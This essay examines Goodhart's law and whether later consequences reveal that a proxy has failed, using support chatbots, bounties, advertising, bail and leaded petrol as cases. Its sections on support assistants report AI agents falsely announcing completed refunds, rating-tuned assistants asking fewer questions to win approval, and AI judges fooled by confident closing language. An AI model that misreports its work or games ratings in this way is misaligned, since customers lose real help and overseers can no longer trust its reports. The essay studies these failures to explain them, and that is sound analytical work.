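# Real-world consequences as the final test of whether a proxy has failed

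## Proxies, evaluators and the appeal to consequences

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people optimise or reward in place of what they want, which is called the true objective. Schools use exam scores as a proxy for knowledge, and companies use customer ratings as a proxy for good service. People turn to proxies because the true objective is slow, expensive or impossible to observe, and because the two have usually moved together in the past. When somebody works hard to raise the proxy, it can stop tracking the true objective, and the people who check the results may not notice at the time. Some failures show up within days and others may never show up, so the common reassurance that people will notice once the bad effects arrive holds for some failures better than others.

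### Goodhart's law

Economists and computer scientists call this divergence Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original remark, from a 1975 paper on monetary policy, that a regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits the more familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and its spread to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

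Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a student. Knowledge and exam results ordinarily go together, but a student under enough pressure to pass may cheat, which raises the score and adds nothing to the understanding. Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms, which often occur together, and exams can illustrate them all:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest students.
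- Extremal: extreme values of the proxy occur in conditions where the old relationship no longer holds, so a near-perfect mark from someone who has memorised every past paper is a poor guide to what that person understands.
- Causal: the people who use the proxy intervene in a way that breaks its link to the goal, as when a school drills exam technique and scores rise without the knowledge.
- Adversarial: someone with different goals exploits the proxy, as the cheating student does.

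Every practical measure has some error, so the regressional mechanism is unavoidable, but it need not do harm. Suppose the goal and the error follow independent bell curves, and the goad has three times the variance of the error. A formula that Majka and El-Mhamdi derive then puts the expected goal at about three quarters of the proxy's value under very strict selection on the proxy. They call this case benign because the goal keeps rising, though more slowly than the proxy. In another of their cases, extreme errors are far more common than under a bell curve, and large errors tend to go with low values of the goal. Stricter selection then drives the expected goal down towards its minimum.

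Results from simulations are similarly mixed. Karwowski and colleagues optimised imperfect rewards in small artificial decision problems. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward first rose and then dropped as optimisation pressure grew, as Goodhart's law predicts. So a proxy can be imperfect without having failed. The term "proxy failure" fits only cases where the proxy improves under optimisation while the true objective stalls or gets worse.

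### A support assistant tuned on ratings

A company might run a customer-support assistant, a language model that can chat with customers, look up accounts and issue refunds. At the end of each chat, the customer rates it from one to five, and the company tunes the assistant to earn higher ratings. The rating is a proxy for the true objective, which is that the customer's problem stays solved.

A customer writes that her subscription has charged her twice. The assistant apologises, refunds the second charge within a minute and tells her the problem is fixed. She gives it five stars. A supervisor who reads the transcript finds a courteous exchange that followed the refund policy. An automated checker compares the transcript with the company's database and confirms that the refund was issued. But the customer has two accounts under two email addresses, each with a live subscription, and a month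 later both bill her again. The assistant could have discovered this by asking a few more questions, but a customer who only wants her money back might well have given that longer chat a lower rating.

The customer, the supervisor and the checker are all evaluators, meaning any person, test or model that judges a result. None of them made a careless mistake. They judged the results before anyone could know the later effects, and what they approved was acceptable given what could be known at the time.

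If a customer is refunded for a double charge and then charged twice again, the assistant gave a wrong answer, but this one case is not yet a proxy failure. The proxy fails if tuning on ratings shifts the assistant towards quick refunds across thousands of chats, so that the average rating rises while fewer problems stay solved. That failure surfaces when people learn of it through its consequences and attribute it to the proxy. The second double charge is not enough by itself, because the customer may complain and get another refund without anyone connecting her case to how the company tunes its assistant.

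Companies do tune on signals of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta trained a model to predict which chatbot replies would earn a heart reaction, then added that prediction to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. When they tested the result on live users with the heaviest weight on hearts, heart reactions rose by 28% while the average helpfulness score fell by about 16%. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% (people often leave a heart as they sign off), and the tuned assistants asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as before. The heart-predicting model was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. The helpfulness score is itself a model's estimate of what paid annotators would prefer, so strictly the experiment shows only that one proxy rose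 while another fell. Still, an assistant that ends conversations early and asks fewer questions closely resembles the one in the double-charge story.

### How far the evaluators can miss a failure

The story depends on three evaluators approving the same bad result. Studies of support chats suggest this is plausible, at least for evaluators who judge by how the conversation reads.

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, asked three people to rate 150 conversations between AI agents and simulated customers, without telling them whether the agent had done the job. The agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations the panel rated as satisfying and in 57.3% of the whole sample, so a satisfied rating carried practically no information about success. An AI judge in the role of a shopper, with no access to the agent's actions, did little better. A second AI judge worked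 from a supervisor's rubric and had the full record of the agent's actions. Of the conversations it accepted, 20.0% had failed, against 40.2% in the pool it judged, so access to the evidence helps. The human panel, though, were reading other people's conversations and had no money of their own at stake.

AI judges have trouble detecting false reports of success, even when they have the record. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that make such reports, such as an airline agent that reports a $686 refund when the database shows none. In simulated airline and retail tasks, false reports of success made up just under half of all failures. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as a sign of completion. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65 at distinguishing real successes from falsely reported ones, on a scale where 0.5 is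 chance and 1 is perfect.

Customers' ratings sometimes reveal dissatisfaction that people and models miss when reading their words. In *What sentiment analysis can't see*, Potteiger (2026) had a language model estimate satisfaction from the transcripts of an online fundraising platform and compared its estimates with the customers' own ratings. The model caught only 31% of the low ratings. One customer, whose donation had gone out twice and who was still waiting for the refund, gave the lowest possible score, while the model estimated four out of five. Potteiger works for the company whose software did the labelling, but this result is unfavorable to it. Only 5.55% of the 70,450 conversations had a customer rating.

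A better check could have found these failures as soon as the chat ended, because the refund was already missing from the database and the order was still open. The double charge is harder to catch because the refund was real, the database agreed with the transcript, and the customer was sincerely pleased. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time (2026)* argues that feedback collected during an interaction can mislead when the consequences come later. In the experiments in *RLHS (2025)*, models tuned on immediate ratings scored higher on immediate satisfaction but lower on ratings given in hindsight than models tuned on simulated hindsight.

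### The appeal to consequences

Someone could accept all this and still not worry, because a wrong answer has its effects even when an evaluator mistakenly approves it. A confident closing message changes what a reader of the transcript believes, but it doesn't affect next month's billing run. Optimising for approval can distort the evaluator's judgement, but the consequences don't depend on that judgement. On this view, a company can work with a flawed proxy as long as it watches what happens afterwards and corrects course.

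Much everyday experience supports the appeal to consequences. An inspector can certify a bridge despite an engineer's miscalculation, but the bridge will still stand or fall once lorries start to cross it. A firm can make its accounts look better than they are for years, and its auditors can approve them, but when a loan comes due the firm either can repay it or can't. Anyone can see these results without having to trust an expert. When a bridge falls, investigators also have the wreckage and the drawings, and a fair idea of where to start.

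In customer support, a customer's return can reveal a failure, much as a loan coming due can. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 680,676 support chats on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. Customers rated only 17% of the chats, but the company could check for a repeat contact after every one, and in 43% of cases the customer was back within seven days about the same issue. Some will have returned for harmless reasons, such as asking when a refund would arrive, but the repeat contacts still revealed many unsolved problems, regardless of what anyone thought of the original chat.

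There is also some evidence that checking against the facts reduces false reports of success from agents and judges. In the telecom tasks that Advani examined, the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently, and false announcements of success made up 3% of failures instead of nearly half. Advani warns that it would take more environments of this type to show that the checking is the cause. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, fitted an AI judge's written instructions to conversations whose true outcomes they knew. The judge then passed 11.5% of failed conversations as successes, against 17.3% for a judge with generic instructions. The difference is only three conversations, so it is weak evidence at most. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues also explain that developers use judges because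 checking the real outcome is often expensive or slow, and in a live system it can mean issuing the refund in question.

The bridge and the firm have a weakness as examples, though, because people can only draw examples from failures that came to light. Someone who relies on a particular proxy now has to break the general belief that errors have effects into four questions about that proxy.

1. Will the failure show? The double charge appears on a bank statement. If the assistant had instead recommended a tariff that was slightly too expensive, the customer would have paid a little more each month, with no event to alert her or the company. Some writers on AI risk fear the same thing on a much larger scale, with measured results improving for years while things that nobody measures decline.

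2. When will it show? A repeat contact on day thirty falls outside a seven-day window, so the records would count the double-charge chat as solved.

3. In what measure will it show? A customer who gives up and takes her business elsewhere makes no repeat contact, and in that statistic she looks the same as a customer whose problem stayed solved. Measures of the same chats can also disagree. On Taobao, Wang and colleagues found that giving suitable chats to an AI agent under human supervision lowered ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale, with no significant change in repeat contacts. Anyone who wants to know whether the agent solved fewer problems must first decide which of the two to believe. Medical researchers face a similar choice when a trial measures an early marker in place of the illness that patients care about.

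4. Will it show in time to act? A second refund repairs one double charge. If the pattern takes a year to emerge, the company may by then have tuned several further versions of the assistant on the same ratings, and let go the staff who used to ask the extra questions.

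## What consequences must do to settle whether a proxy failed

People who trust consequences to expose a bad proxy usually believe three things at once:

1. A proxy failure consists in bad consequences.
2. Sooner or later, people will learn of the failure from those consequences.
3. They will learn of it early enough to correct it.

Each of these can be true while the next is false, so good grounds for one are not yet grounds for the others.

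A proxy's failure consists in bad consequences almost by definition. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by Neth, says as a first pass that a proxy fails if maximising it eventually lowers true utility, a number for how good things really are. In one of the paper's examples, true utility is the sum of happiness (x) and beauty (y), which compete for limited resources. Neither can fall below zero, and any combination is possible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best combination is about 3.32 of each, a total of 6.64. Suppose people start with 3 of each and maximise happiness alone because beauty is hard to measure. Happiness rises to about 4.25 and beauty falls to zero, so true utility falls from 6 to about 4.25. Neth's definition doesn't mention an observer, so the proxy has failed even if nobody ever notices that the beauty has gone.

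The support assistant's slightly expensive tariff is an everyday case of bad consequences without discovery. A failure that never surfaces is a silent failure.

People can also discover a failure and still not correct it. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, points to standardised tests and the journal impact factor, which scores scientific journals by how often other papers cite them. Both remain in use despite widespread dissatisfaction. Braganza calls this lock-in, meaning that competitors know the measure serves the goal badly, but competition limits their ability to act on that knowledge.

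A proof that a proxy will eventually fail may not establish when it will fail. Neth discusses a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about proxies that leave out some of the things people value. Under the theorem, if maximising the proxy leads to a final state, everything the proxy omits falls to its lowest possible level. Neth points out that this result concerns the long run, and that nobody can derive a rate from it without further assumptions.

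Whether and how soon people discover that a proxy has failed depends on how consequences can settle the question. Someone can examine the consequences and conclude that the proxy failed, or competition can eliminate the people and firms that follow it without anyone having to reach a conclusion.

### Reading an outcome

In 1902 the French colonial government of Hanoi, afraid of plague, began to pay rat catchers for every dead rat, and later paid residents one cent for every tail. According to *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024), deliveries soared, but people started to see live rats without tails in the city, and some residents bred rats for the bounty. When the government ended the scheme, the breeders released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged. Four conditions had to be met before anyone could conclude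 from these events that the bounty had failed.

For consequences to show that a proxy failed, the failure must leave a trace, meaning a lasting difference in the world. Tailless rats were an unusually good trace, because hardly anything except the bounty would produce so many of them. Putting a customer on the wrong tariff leaves a much fainter trace, because her bills look like everyone else's. In a company, the trace must also reach the outcome record, the data about later events from which people learn what happened.

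Somebody had to see the trace and connect it with the proxy. A visitor who had never heard of the bounty would have learned little from seeing a rat without a tail. In the double-charge story, the customer has the bank statement, but only the engineers know about the tuning.

The observer also needed a comparison with what would have happened without the bounty. Rats in the sewers after months of payments don't prove that the payments were useless, because there might otherwise have been more. John and colleagues note that a continuous rat census wasn't feasible. Even a perfect count before and after can mislead. In Neth's example, people who start with 2 of each good and maximise happiness also end with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. Their total has risen from 4 to 4.25, so they might well think they chose a good proxy, although a balanced use of the same resources would have given them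 6.64. In practice the right comparison is often missing, or too noisy to show anything.

Finally, the observer needed a standard of value by which the result was bad. The government wanted fewer rats, but a resident who profited from farming them had no complaint about the scheme. John and colleagues treat every claim of proxy failure as relative to a particular goal. Their example is aspartame, a sweetener that triggers sweet taste very strongly while supplying little energy. Sweet taste evolved as a guide to energy-rich food, so relative to the evolutionary goal it has failed as a proxy. Yet dieters want sweetness with little energy, and no further measurement of aspartame would show which goal to use. The goal may be hard to define, but Braganza warns that people who avoid defining it can't see when a measure departs from it.

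### The regress of evaluators

The person who reads an outcome is another evaluator. An analyst who counts repeat contacts over seven days would miss the second double charge, just as the supervisor did. A colleague who checks again at ninety days can correct the analyst, but effects that appear after a year may show that he was wrong too. If the supervisor was unreliable because she judged before all the effects were in, so is everyone after her, and appealing to consequences seems to postpone the verdict indefinitely.

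A later evaluator can improve on an earlier one without being infallible, because he may have evidence the earlier one lacked. The second double charge is in the billing records at ninety days, but it wasn't there when the chat ended. Similarly, Braganza observes that journals would ideally know whether other researchers can replicate a study before accepting it, but that information doesn't exist yet. The regress would be fatal only if no verdict counted until a later one had confirmed it. A company deciding whether to keep tuning its assistant on ratings needs only enough evidence for that decision, not a final account of every chat.

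This reply seems right, but it assumes that the later evaluator is better placed. Extra evidence helps only if the evaluator uses it, and the AI judges in Advani's tests often didn't. Evidence can also be lost over time. After ninety days, the company may have deleted the chat logs, the customer may have forgotten exactly what she asked, and an unrelated price change may have altered her bills. Somebody may even have tampered with the records.

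A harder problem arises when the later evaluator relies on the same proxy. In *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, an earlier version of his theory, Braganza (2019) argues that misdirected effort would stay hidden as long as the proxy remained the central tool for evaluating the system. For example, a company that judges a year of tuning by the year's average rating learns almost nothing about whether problems stay solved.

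The proxy can also influence who does the later evaluation. In the 2022 paper, Braganza notes that the winners of a competition typically set its criteria, so successful scientists largely decide what good science is. If universities promote people for publishing often, the senior scientists who later assess that policy will have done well under it, so they won't be independent of it, even if they assess it fairly.

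Braganza's 2019 paper also contains the best reason to think that a chain of evaluators can make progress. Some parts of a goal are hard to assess or become apparent only in the long term. A measure of one of these stays informative while it plays only a minor role in the competition, because nobody has much to gain by distorting it. His example is replication, which can expose a problem with counting publications because careers have depended far more on the count than on whether findings hold up when others repeat the experiment. If universities began to hire on replication rates, researchers would have a reason to distort that measure too. A later evaluator therefore needs evidence that the earlier competition gave nobody a reason to distort. A long wait doesn't guarantee such evidence, and sometimes it is available early.

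### Selection as a judge

Competition can remove a failing proxy even if nobody interprets the outcome correctly. John and colleagues imagine a corporation whose management wants profit and therefore rewards the sales department for revenue. The department rewards its staff for the number of telephone calls they make, so they keep calls short, even when staying on the line would have led to a sale. The number of calls rises while revenue and profit fall. Managers who want to keep their jobs have a strong reason to find the fault. If none of them does, the firm may go bankrupt, which would also end its call target.

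John and colleagues describe market selection as a "hard constraint" on proxy failure within a business. They call this a proxy cascade, because pressure for profit at the top limits how far the measures at every lower level can drift. Rival firms with better targets take the business, which provides a counterfactual comparison without anyone having to construct one. A firm that can't pay its bills closes, so people don't have to agree on a standard of value either. Economists rely on this reasoning so heavily that they tend to treat a practice's survival as evidence that it works. Many firms pay fixed wages, for instance, and economists infer from this that pay for measured performance must often backfire.

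Competitors may instead survive by scoring well on the proxy itself. Braganza simulated this case, typically with a hundred agents. Each agent has some talent, a level of effort and a practice, meaning a way of working that it has learned from others. The practice is a direction between two axes, one for the proxy and one for the goal, and the agent's score on each axis is its effort multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the practice and that axis. With 45 degrees between the axes, an agent that puts ten units of effort purely into the proxy scores 10 on the proxy and about 7 on the goal. The scores are reversed for an agent that puts the same effort purely into the goal.

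In every round, the agents adjust their effort based on how the others are doing. Agents whose proxy scores fall below a threshold then risk removal, with a chance of about one in ten in most runs. Each replacement inherits the practice of a randomly chosen agent above the threshold, with a small random change.

Only the proxy score affects which agents are removed, so the agent that did more for the goal is the one at risk of removal. When Braganza gave the agents no motive except to compete, the average practice drifted towards the proxy, and faster when competition was more intense. Some talented agents lost even though they contributed more to the goal than many of the winners. In these runs, agents inherited their practices and chose only their effort, so none of them had decided to adopt a worse practice.

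When Braganza also gave the agents some concern for the goal, the drift stopped well short of complete devotion to the proxy, though much corruption remained. The agents held back because they valued the goal for its own sake, while selection on the proxy pushed the other way throughout. A simulation can't measure how strong these forces are in real laboratories or firms, but this one shows that selection can itself spread a proxy failure.

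Whether selection corrects a failure or spreads it depends on what competitors need in order to survive. Short sales calls cost a firm revenue, which it needs to survive. But an assistant that steers customers to an expensive tariff brings in more revenue, so competition would favour the company with the worse assistant, at least until customers noticed and left. John and colleagues give larger examples of this mismatch. Profit doesn't include the harm that carbon emissions do to third parties unless a government taxes them, and food companies can profit from products that exploit addictive eating. In an interview, the University of Bonn's *What do peacock’s feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), Braganza says that a firm whose faulty indicators led it to make unusable products would not survive, but that consumption and profit are "also just proxy measures".

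Selection is also slow and imprecise. John and colleagues suggest that some failures may be visible inside firms today only because markets have not yet had time to respond to them. Poor proxies can persist because better information would cost too much, or because anyone who abandons the proxy alone will suffer for it. When Princeton University tried to curb grade inflation, no other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually dropped the policy.

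A bankruptcy also doesn't show which proxy was at fault. A firm can collapse because of its call target, its debts or a recession, and its managers may take the same target to their next employer. The failure then ends at the first firm without anyone having recognized it, and another firm can repeat it.

It is hard to say what would select among whole societies. Braganza argues that the market selects among firms, but that generally nothing above the market selects it, and that the same is true of academia. Efficient firms could therefore make up a market that serves people badly. He posits this more than he demonstrates it, and a critic could reply that countries compete too, and copy institutions that work elsewhere. But countries are few and seldom disappear, and they compete for wealth and power, which may differ from what their citizens want.

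### Failures that nobody could discover

Sometimes neither route is available. Suppose an assistant tuned on ratings steered customers to needlessly expensive tariffs for a year, and the company then closed the service and deleted every record of it. No analyst can examine the outcome, and no rival has driven the company out of business. Did the proxy fail?

Some philosophers have tied truth so closely to discovery that, for them, the answer is not obvious. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American founder of pragmatism, proposed in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) that the truth is the opinion on which all who investigate will ultimately agree. He recognized that small forgotten facts and the contents of lost books pose a difficulty, because no one will ever recover them. He answered that nobody is entitled to assume that a question with a clear meaning would stay unsettled if people investigated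 it for long enough. His later work put more weight on what investigators would agree on if they continued for long enough, even if they never do. On a generous reading, this view allows that the proxy failed in the case of the deleted records, because an investigator who had compared the bills in time would have found the failure.

A realist doesn't need the generous reading. On the realist's view, the customers either paid more than they had to or they didn't, whether or not anyone can find out. Neth's definition fits this view, since whether true utility goes down doesn't depend on the evidence. The realist can also object that if a failure existed only while somebody could discover it, the company could abolish the failure by deleting the last of the evidence, when surely the deletion would only hide it.

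Peirce's approach is more convincing when applied to the standard of value. A failure has to be a loss by the standards of the people whose objective it is. If those people would never mind an alleged loss, however much they learned about it or reflected on it, it's hard to see whose objective would have suffered. The expensive tariff is different, because the customers would certainly mind if they knew.

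In *A Logical Analysis of Some Value Concepts* (1963), the American logician Frederic Fitch published an argument that challenges any view on which every truth can be discovered. Fitch credits it to an anonymous referee, whom historians later identified as Alonzo Church. Here is the argument applied to the statement "this proxy failed and nobody ever finds out that it failed".

1. Assume that the statement is true of some proxy.
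2. Assume also that somebody could discover any truth. Then somebody could discover this one.
3. Whoever discovered it would know both halves, and so would know that the proxy failed.
4. That person would also know that nobody ever finds out that it failed. People can know only what is true, so nobody ever does find out.
5. Somebody would then have found out and nobody would have, which is a contradiction. So nobody could discover the statement.

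Let p stand for "this proxy failed" and Kp for "somebody at some time knows that p". Then K(p ∧ ¬Kp) can't be true, because it implies both Kp and ¬Kp.

Either every truth is known to somebody at some time, or some truths cannot be discovered. It is very hard to believe that every proxy failure in history has been or will be noticed, and the argument applies equally to every other kind of fact. Many philosophers therefore reject the idea that all truths are discoverable, while others narrow it. Neil Tennant, for example, limits it to statements that somebody could know without contradiction, which excludes the statement above.

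Fitch's argument doesn't determine how hard it is to discover that a proxy failed. An audit tomorrow might establish it. But nobody can establish both that a proxy failed and that nobody ever finds out, because the discovery would make the second part false. For the same reason, nobody can list their own silent failures, though they can have good evidence that they have some. If an auditor examines a random half of the proxies a company has retired and finds that a third of them had failed, the auditor can reasonably conclude that some of the others failed too, without being able to name one.

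## Judging whether a failure will show in any outcome

One proxy can fail in several ways, some much easier to see than others. The support assistant tuned on ratings might issue refunds that don't solve the problem, steer people to slightly expensive tariffs, or turn away honest customers. Judging whether consequences would expose a failure therefore requires considering one possible failure at a time.

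1. Would it stop something that people depend on from working?
2. Would it change a recorded outcome by more than chance does?
3. Would it cause an event, as opposed to the absence of a gain?
4. Would the records cover everyone it affects?
5. Would the harm come soon enough, and fall heavily enough on particular people, for someone to trace it?
6. Would people still judge by today's standard when it came?

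If the answer to question 1 is yes, the failure will almost certainly show in an outcome. Otherwise, a no to any of the other questions can be enough to keep it hidden until somebody looks for it.

### Failures that show themselves

Some failures break a hard constraint, a condition that must hold for a thing to work at all. The Hubble Space Telescope, for example, needed a main mirror of the right shape. The manufacturer polished the mirror to match an optical measuring device, whose readings were a proxy for that shape. Technicians had set one of the device's lenses about 1.3 millimetres out of place, so matching the device more closely brought the mirror closer to the wrong shape. Cruder tests pointed to an error, but the team discounted them because it trusted the device more. NASA launched the telescope in April 1990 and announced by the end of June that the mirror couldn't bring starlight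 to a sharp focus.

Astronomers could see the failure without a statistical test, because they knew what a star should look like and refocusing the telescope didn't help. Investigators also found the measuring device still set up in the laboratory, so they could trace the fault to it. But the failure only became obvious once the telescope was in orbit, where astronauts had to fit corrective optics more than three years later.

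If a support assistant stopped customers from paying their bills, the failure would show in the same way. Most proxy failures are milder. Customers get somewhat worse service, most put up with it, and a few more than usual leave.

### Harm smaller than the noise

Suppose the company wants to know whether tuning on ratings drives customers away. It assigns customers at random to the tuned assistant or the old one, and a year later it compares the shares who have stayed. The shares will differ a little by chance even if the two assistants are equally good. A standard rule gives the number of customers the company needs in each group:

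n = 16 × variance / effect²

The variance measures how much the outcome differs from customer to customer, and the effect is the smallest difference the company wants to detect. The rule assumes the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no real difference, and detects a real difference of the chosen size 80% of the time.

The number 16 follows from those two percentages. With n customers in each group, the difference between the two averages varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(2 × variance / n), called the standard error. In a 5% test, a difference counts as real only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To be detected 80% of the time, a real effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.8 in total. Setting the effect equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives 15.7 × variance / effect², and statisticians round the 15.7 to 16.

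When each customer either stays or leaves, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share who stay. If 80% normally stay, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. To detect a drop of 5 percentage points, the company needs 16 × 0.16 / 0.05² = 1,024 customers in each group. (The variance is slightly higher at 75%, and allowing for that raises the number to about 1,100.) To detect a drop of half a percentage point, which is one tenth the size, it needs 16 × 0.16 / 0.005² = 102,400 customers in each group, a hundred times as many.

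A company with 20,000 customers can't run the larger test. With 10,000 in each group, the smallest drop in retention it could reliably detect is 1.6 points, and it would miss a half-point drop about six times in seven. If it did detect a half-point drop, it would probably overestimate the damage, because a drop that small would reach statistical significance only if chance made it look larger. Yet at a company with two million customers, a half-point drop means 10,000 more people leaving.

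### Judging advertising by sales

Even financial outcomes may not avoid these problems, though firms record them carefully and have strong reasons to care about them. Advertisers commonly judge online campaigns by clicks, a proxy for profit, and they could check that proxy against sales. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) examines how well this check works, using 25 randomised experiments that large American retailers and financial firms ran with Yahoo. The advertising cost $2.8 million in total, and the median campaign reached over a million people.

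The difficulty is that people's spending varies enormously. Lewis and Rao used the median figures from the retail experiments to construct a typical campaign, which costs $0.14 per person. Over its two weeks, people spend an average of $7 each, with a standard deviation of $75, because purchases are rare but often large. If half of each sale is gross profit, the campaign must raise sales by $0.35 per person to earn a 25% return on its cost.

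By the rule above, a firm needs 16 × 75² / 0.35², or about 735,000 people in each group, to tell this successful campaign from one that had no effect. The firm would usually rather know whether the campaign made a profit. A campaign that broke even would raise sales by $0.28, so the firm would need to detect a difference of $0.07, which takes about 18 million people in each group.

The real experiments were correspondingly imprecise, with a median 95% confidence interval for the return on investment about 100 percentage points wide. A campaign with an estimated profit of 10% might have lost 40% or made 60%. Only three of the 25 experiments were large enough to reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. None could distinguish a 10% return from breaking even, and the most powerful would have needed to be seven times larger to do so. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics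 of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), also puts the median interval at over 100 points. These results cover big, established firms. The same campaign could raise a small firm's sales by a much larger percentage, which would be easier to detect.

Measuring an outcome for longer can make an effect harder to detect if the effect fades. Lewis and Rao show that adding another week of sales weakens the test if that week's expected effect is less than half the average of the earlier weeks. If an advert raises sales by 5% in the first week and 2% in the second, the average is 3.5%, so a third week is worth including only if its expected effect is above 1.75%. Otherwise it adds more noise than information.

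Advertisers deliberately show adverts to people who are already likely to buy, so a difference in sales between people who saw an advert and people who didn't may not be due to the advert. Comparing the two groups is far cheaper than running an experiment, and in 2008 the president of comScore, which sells data to web publishers and advertisers, called this kind of measurement straightforward in the *Harvard Business Review*. Lewis and Rao give the example of an advert that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 from each extra sale, so it pays for itself if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. If the people who see it were already ten percentage points more likely to buy, that difference is 600 times as large as the effect the advertiser is trying to measure.

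eBay's spending on search adverts shows how a company can be misled in this way while having all its own sales data. eBay paid search engines to place its links above the ordinary results, and people who clicked on them often went on to buy something. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, report large field experiments at eBay that tested what the adverts contributed. When the company stopped advertising on searches that included its own name, such as "tablet computer ebay", most of the lost clicks came back through the free link to eBay further down the page. These adverts had no measurable short-term benefit. The customers had been on their way to eBay anyway.

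Blake and colleagues randomly varied eBay's advertising across geographic areas for searches that didn't name eBay. Lewis and Rao, working from a 2013 draft of the study, report that this advertising accounted for an estimated 0.44% of sales, with a 95% interval from −0.77% to 1.66%. That estimate implies a return of −68%, but the top of the interval implies a profit of 16%. On the draft's figures, then, even an experiment whose scale Lewis and Rao put at tens of millions of dollars couldn't rule out that the adverts were profitable. In the published version, Blake and colleagues conclude that the adverts influenced new and infrequent customers, but that the average return was negative because most of the money was spent on frequent customers who would have bought anyway.

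eBay had the sales figures all along, but it had no comparison showing what sales would have been without the adverts. Ordinary trading would not have provided one until somebody switched the adverts off.

### Lost opportunities

A firm that advertises too little has no record of the customers it could have won, whereas one that wastes money on advertising at least has an invoice. Suppose that spending $0.10 per person brings in $0.20 of gross profit, while spending $0.40 brings in $0.60. The smaller campaign returns 100% and the larger one only 50%, but the larger one leaves the firm with $0.20 per person instead of $0.10. A firm that rewards its marketing team for percentage return, as a proxy for profit, would choose the smaller campaign and give up half the profit. This wouldn't cause it to miss any bills, and the proxy would look excellent.

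Lewis and Rao found indirect evidence that real firms make mistakes like this in one direction or the other. Otherwise similar firms in the same industry spend vastly different amounts on advertising, which is hard to explain if they are all spending close to the best amount. Differences between the firms that don't appear in the data may explain some of the gap. But they point out that when information is this scarce, competition won't reliably remove firms that spend the wrong amount.

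The return on a small increase in spending is also harder to measure than the return on a whole campaign. To find out whether $0.15 per person is better than $0.10, a firm has to detect the sales from the extra five cents when some people spend nothing and others spend hundreds of dollars. The uncertainty about the return on the extra money grows as the two spending levels get closer, so experiments are least informative about small adjustments, which are often the ones a firm is considering.

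A support assistant can also miss opportunities. If it doesn't ask the one extra question that would have revealed a better service for the same price, the customer never learns of that service and won't know to complain.

### Outcomes seen only for accepted cases

If a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court learns whether he comes back for his hearing, but if the judge keeps him in jail, nobody learns whether he would have. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses bail as its example of data in which the observed outcomes depend on earlier human decisions.

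Suppose a court wants to release everyone who can safely be released, and evaluates its judges by a proxy, the share of released defendants who miss their hearings. A judge can improve that figure by releasing only the safest people, and can keep improving it by getting stricter. A mistaken release may lead to a missed hearing, but a mistaken detention never produces a record that it was a mistake.

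A refund policy has the same weakness. If the support assistant refuses refunds to people it suspects of fraud, the company can add up its losses on the refunds it paid, but it seldom finds out which of the people it refused were honest.

Statisticians often correct for missing cases by giving more weight to similar cases they observed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that this often doesn't work here, even if the records contain everything the decision-makers knew. When experts consistently turn down one kind of case, there are no accepted cases of that kind to weight more heavily.

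*The Selective Labels Problem* describes a method called contraction, which uses differences between decision-makers to partly get around missing outcomes. Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random, and out of every hundred, a lenient judge releases 90 and a stricter judge releases 80. The outcomes of the lenient judge's 90 are known, so a researcher can have an algorithm pick the ten riskiest of them and treat those ten as detained, which leaves 80. If six of these 80 missed their hearings, compared with eight of the stricter judge's 80, the algorithm chose better at the same release rate. The researcher never has to guess what a detained person would have done. But the method can't show whether the ten people whom even the lenient judge detained should have been released, and they may be the people a critic of the system is worried about.

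### Delayed and diffuse harm

Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, which its makers tested for and could confirm in a laboratory. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) uses it as an example of a harm that no laboratory test of the fuel would have revealed. Lead from exhaust made people less intelligent and more aggressive, but detecting this would have taken a very large test lasting decades, which is what the fuel's widespread use amounted to.

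The harm from lead was slow and spread thinly across many children. A doctor couldn't tell whether lead had lowered one child's intelligence test score by a few points, since children's scores differ by far more than that for other reasons. Almost everyone breathed the same air, so there was hardly anyone unexposed to compare the child with.

At least some people knew what to look for, so Wentworth overstates a little in calling the problems nonobvious. In 1924, five workers died of poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that made the additive, and by 1925 scientists such as Alice Hamilton were warning that exhaust fumes could slowly poison the public. A government committee examined drivers and garage workers over some months and found no good grounds for a ban, though it cautioned that longer experience might show otherwise. Unlike the refinery deaths, the predicted harm to the public was neither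 sudden nor easy to attribute, and the committee's study was far too short to settle the question.

### Standards that shift with the decline

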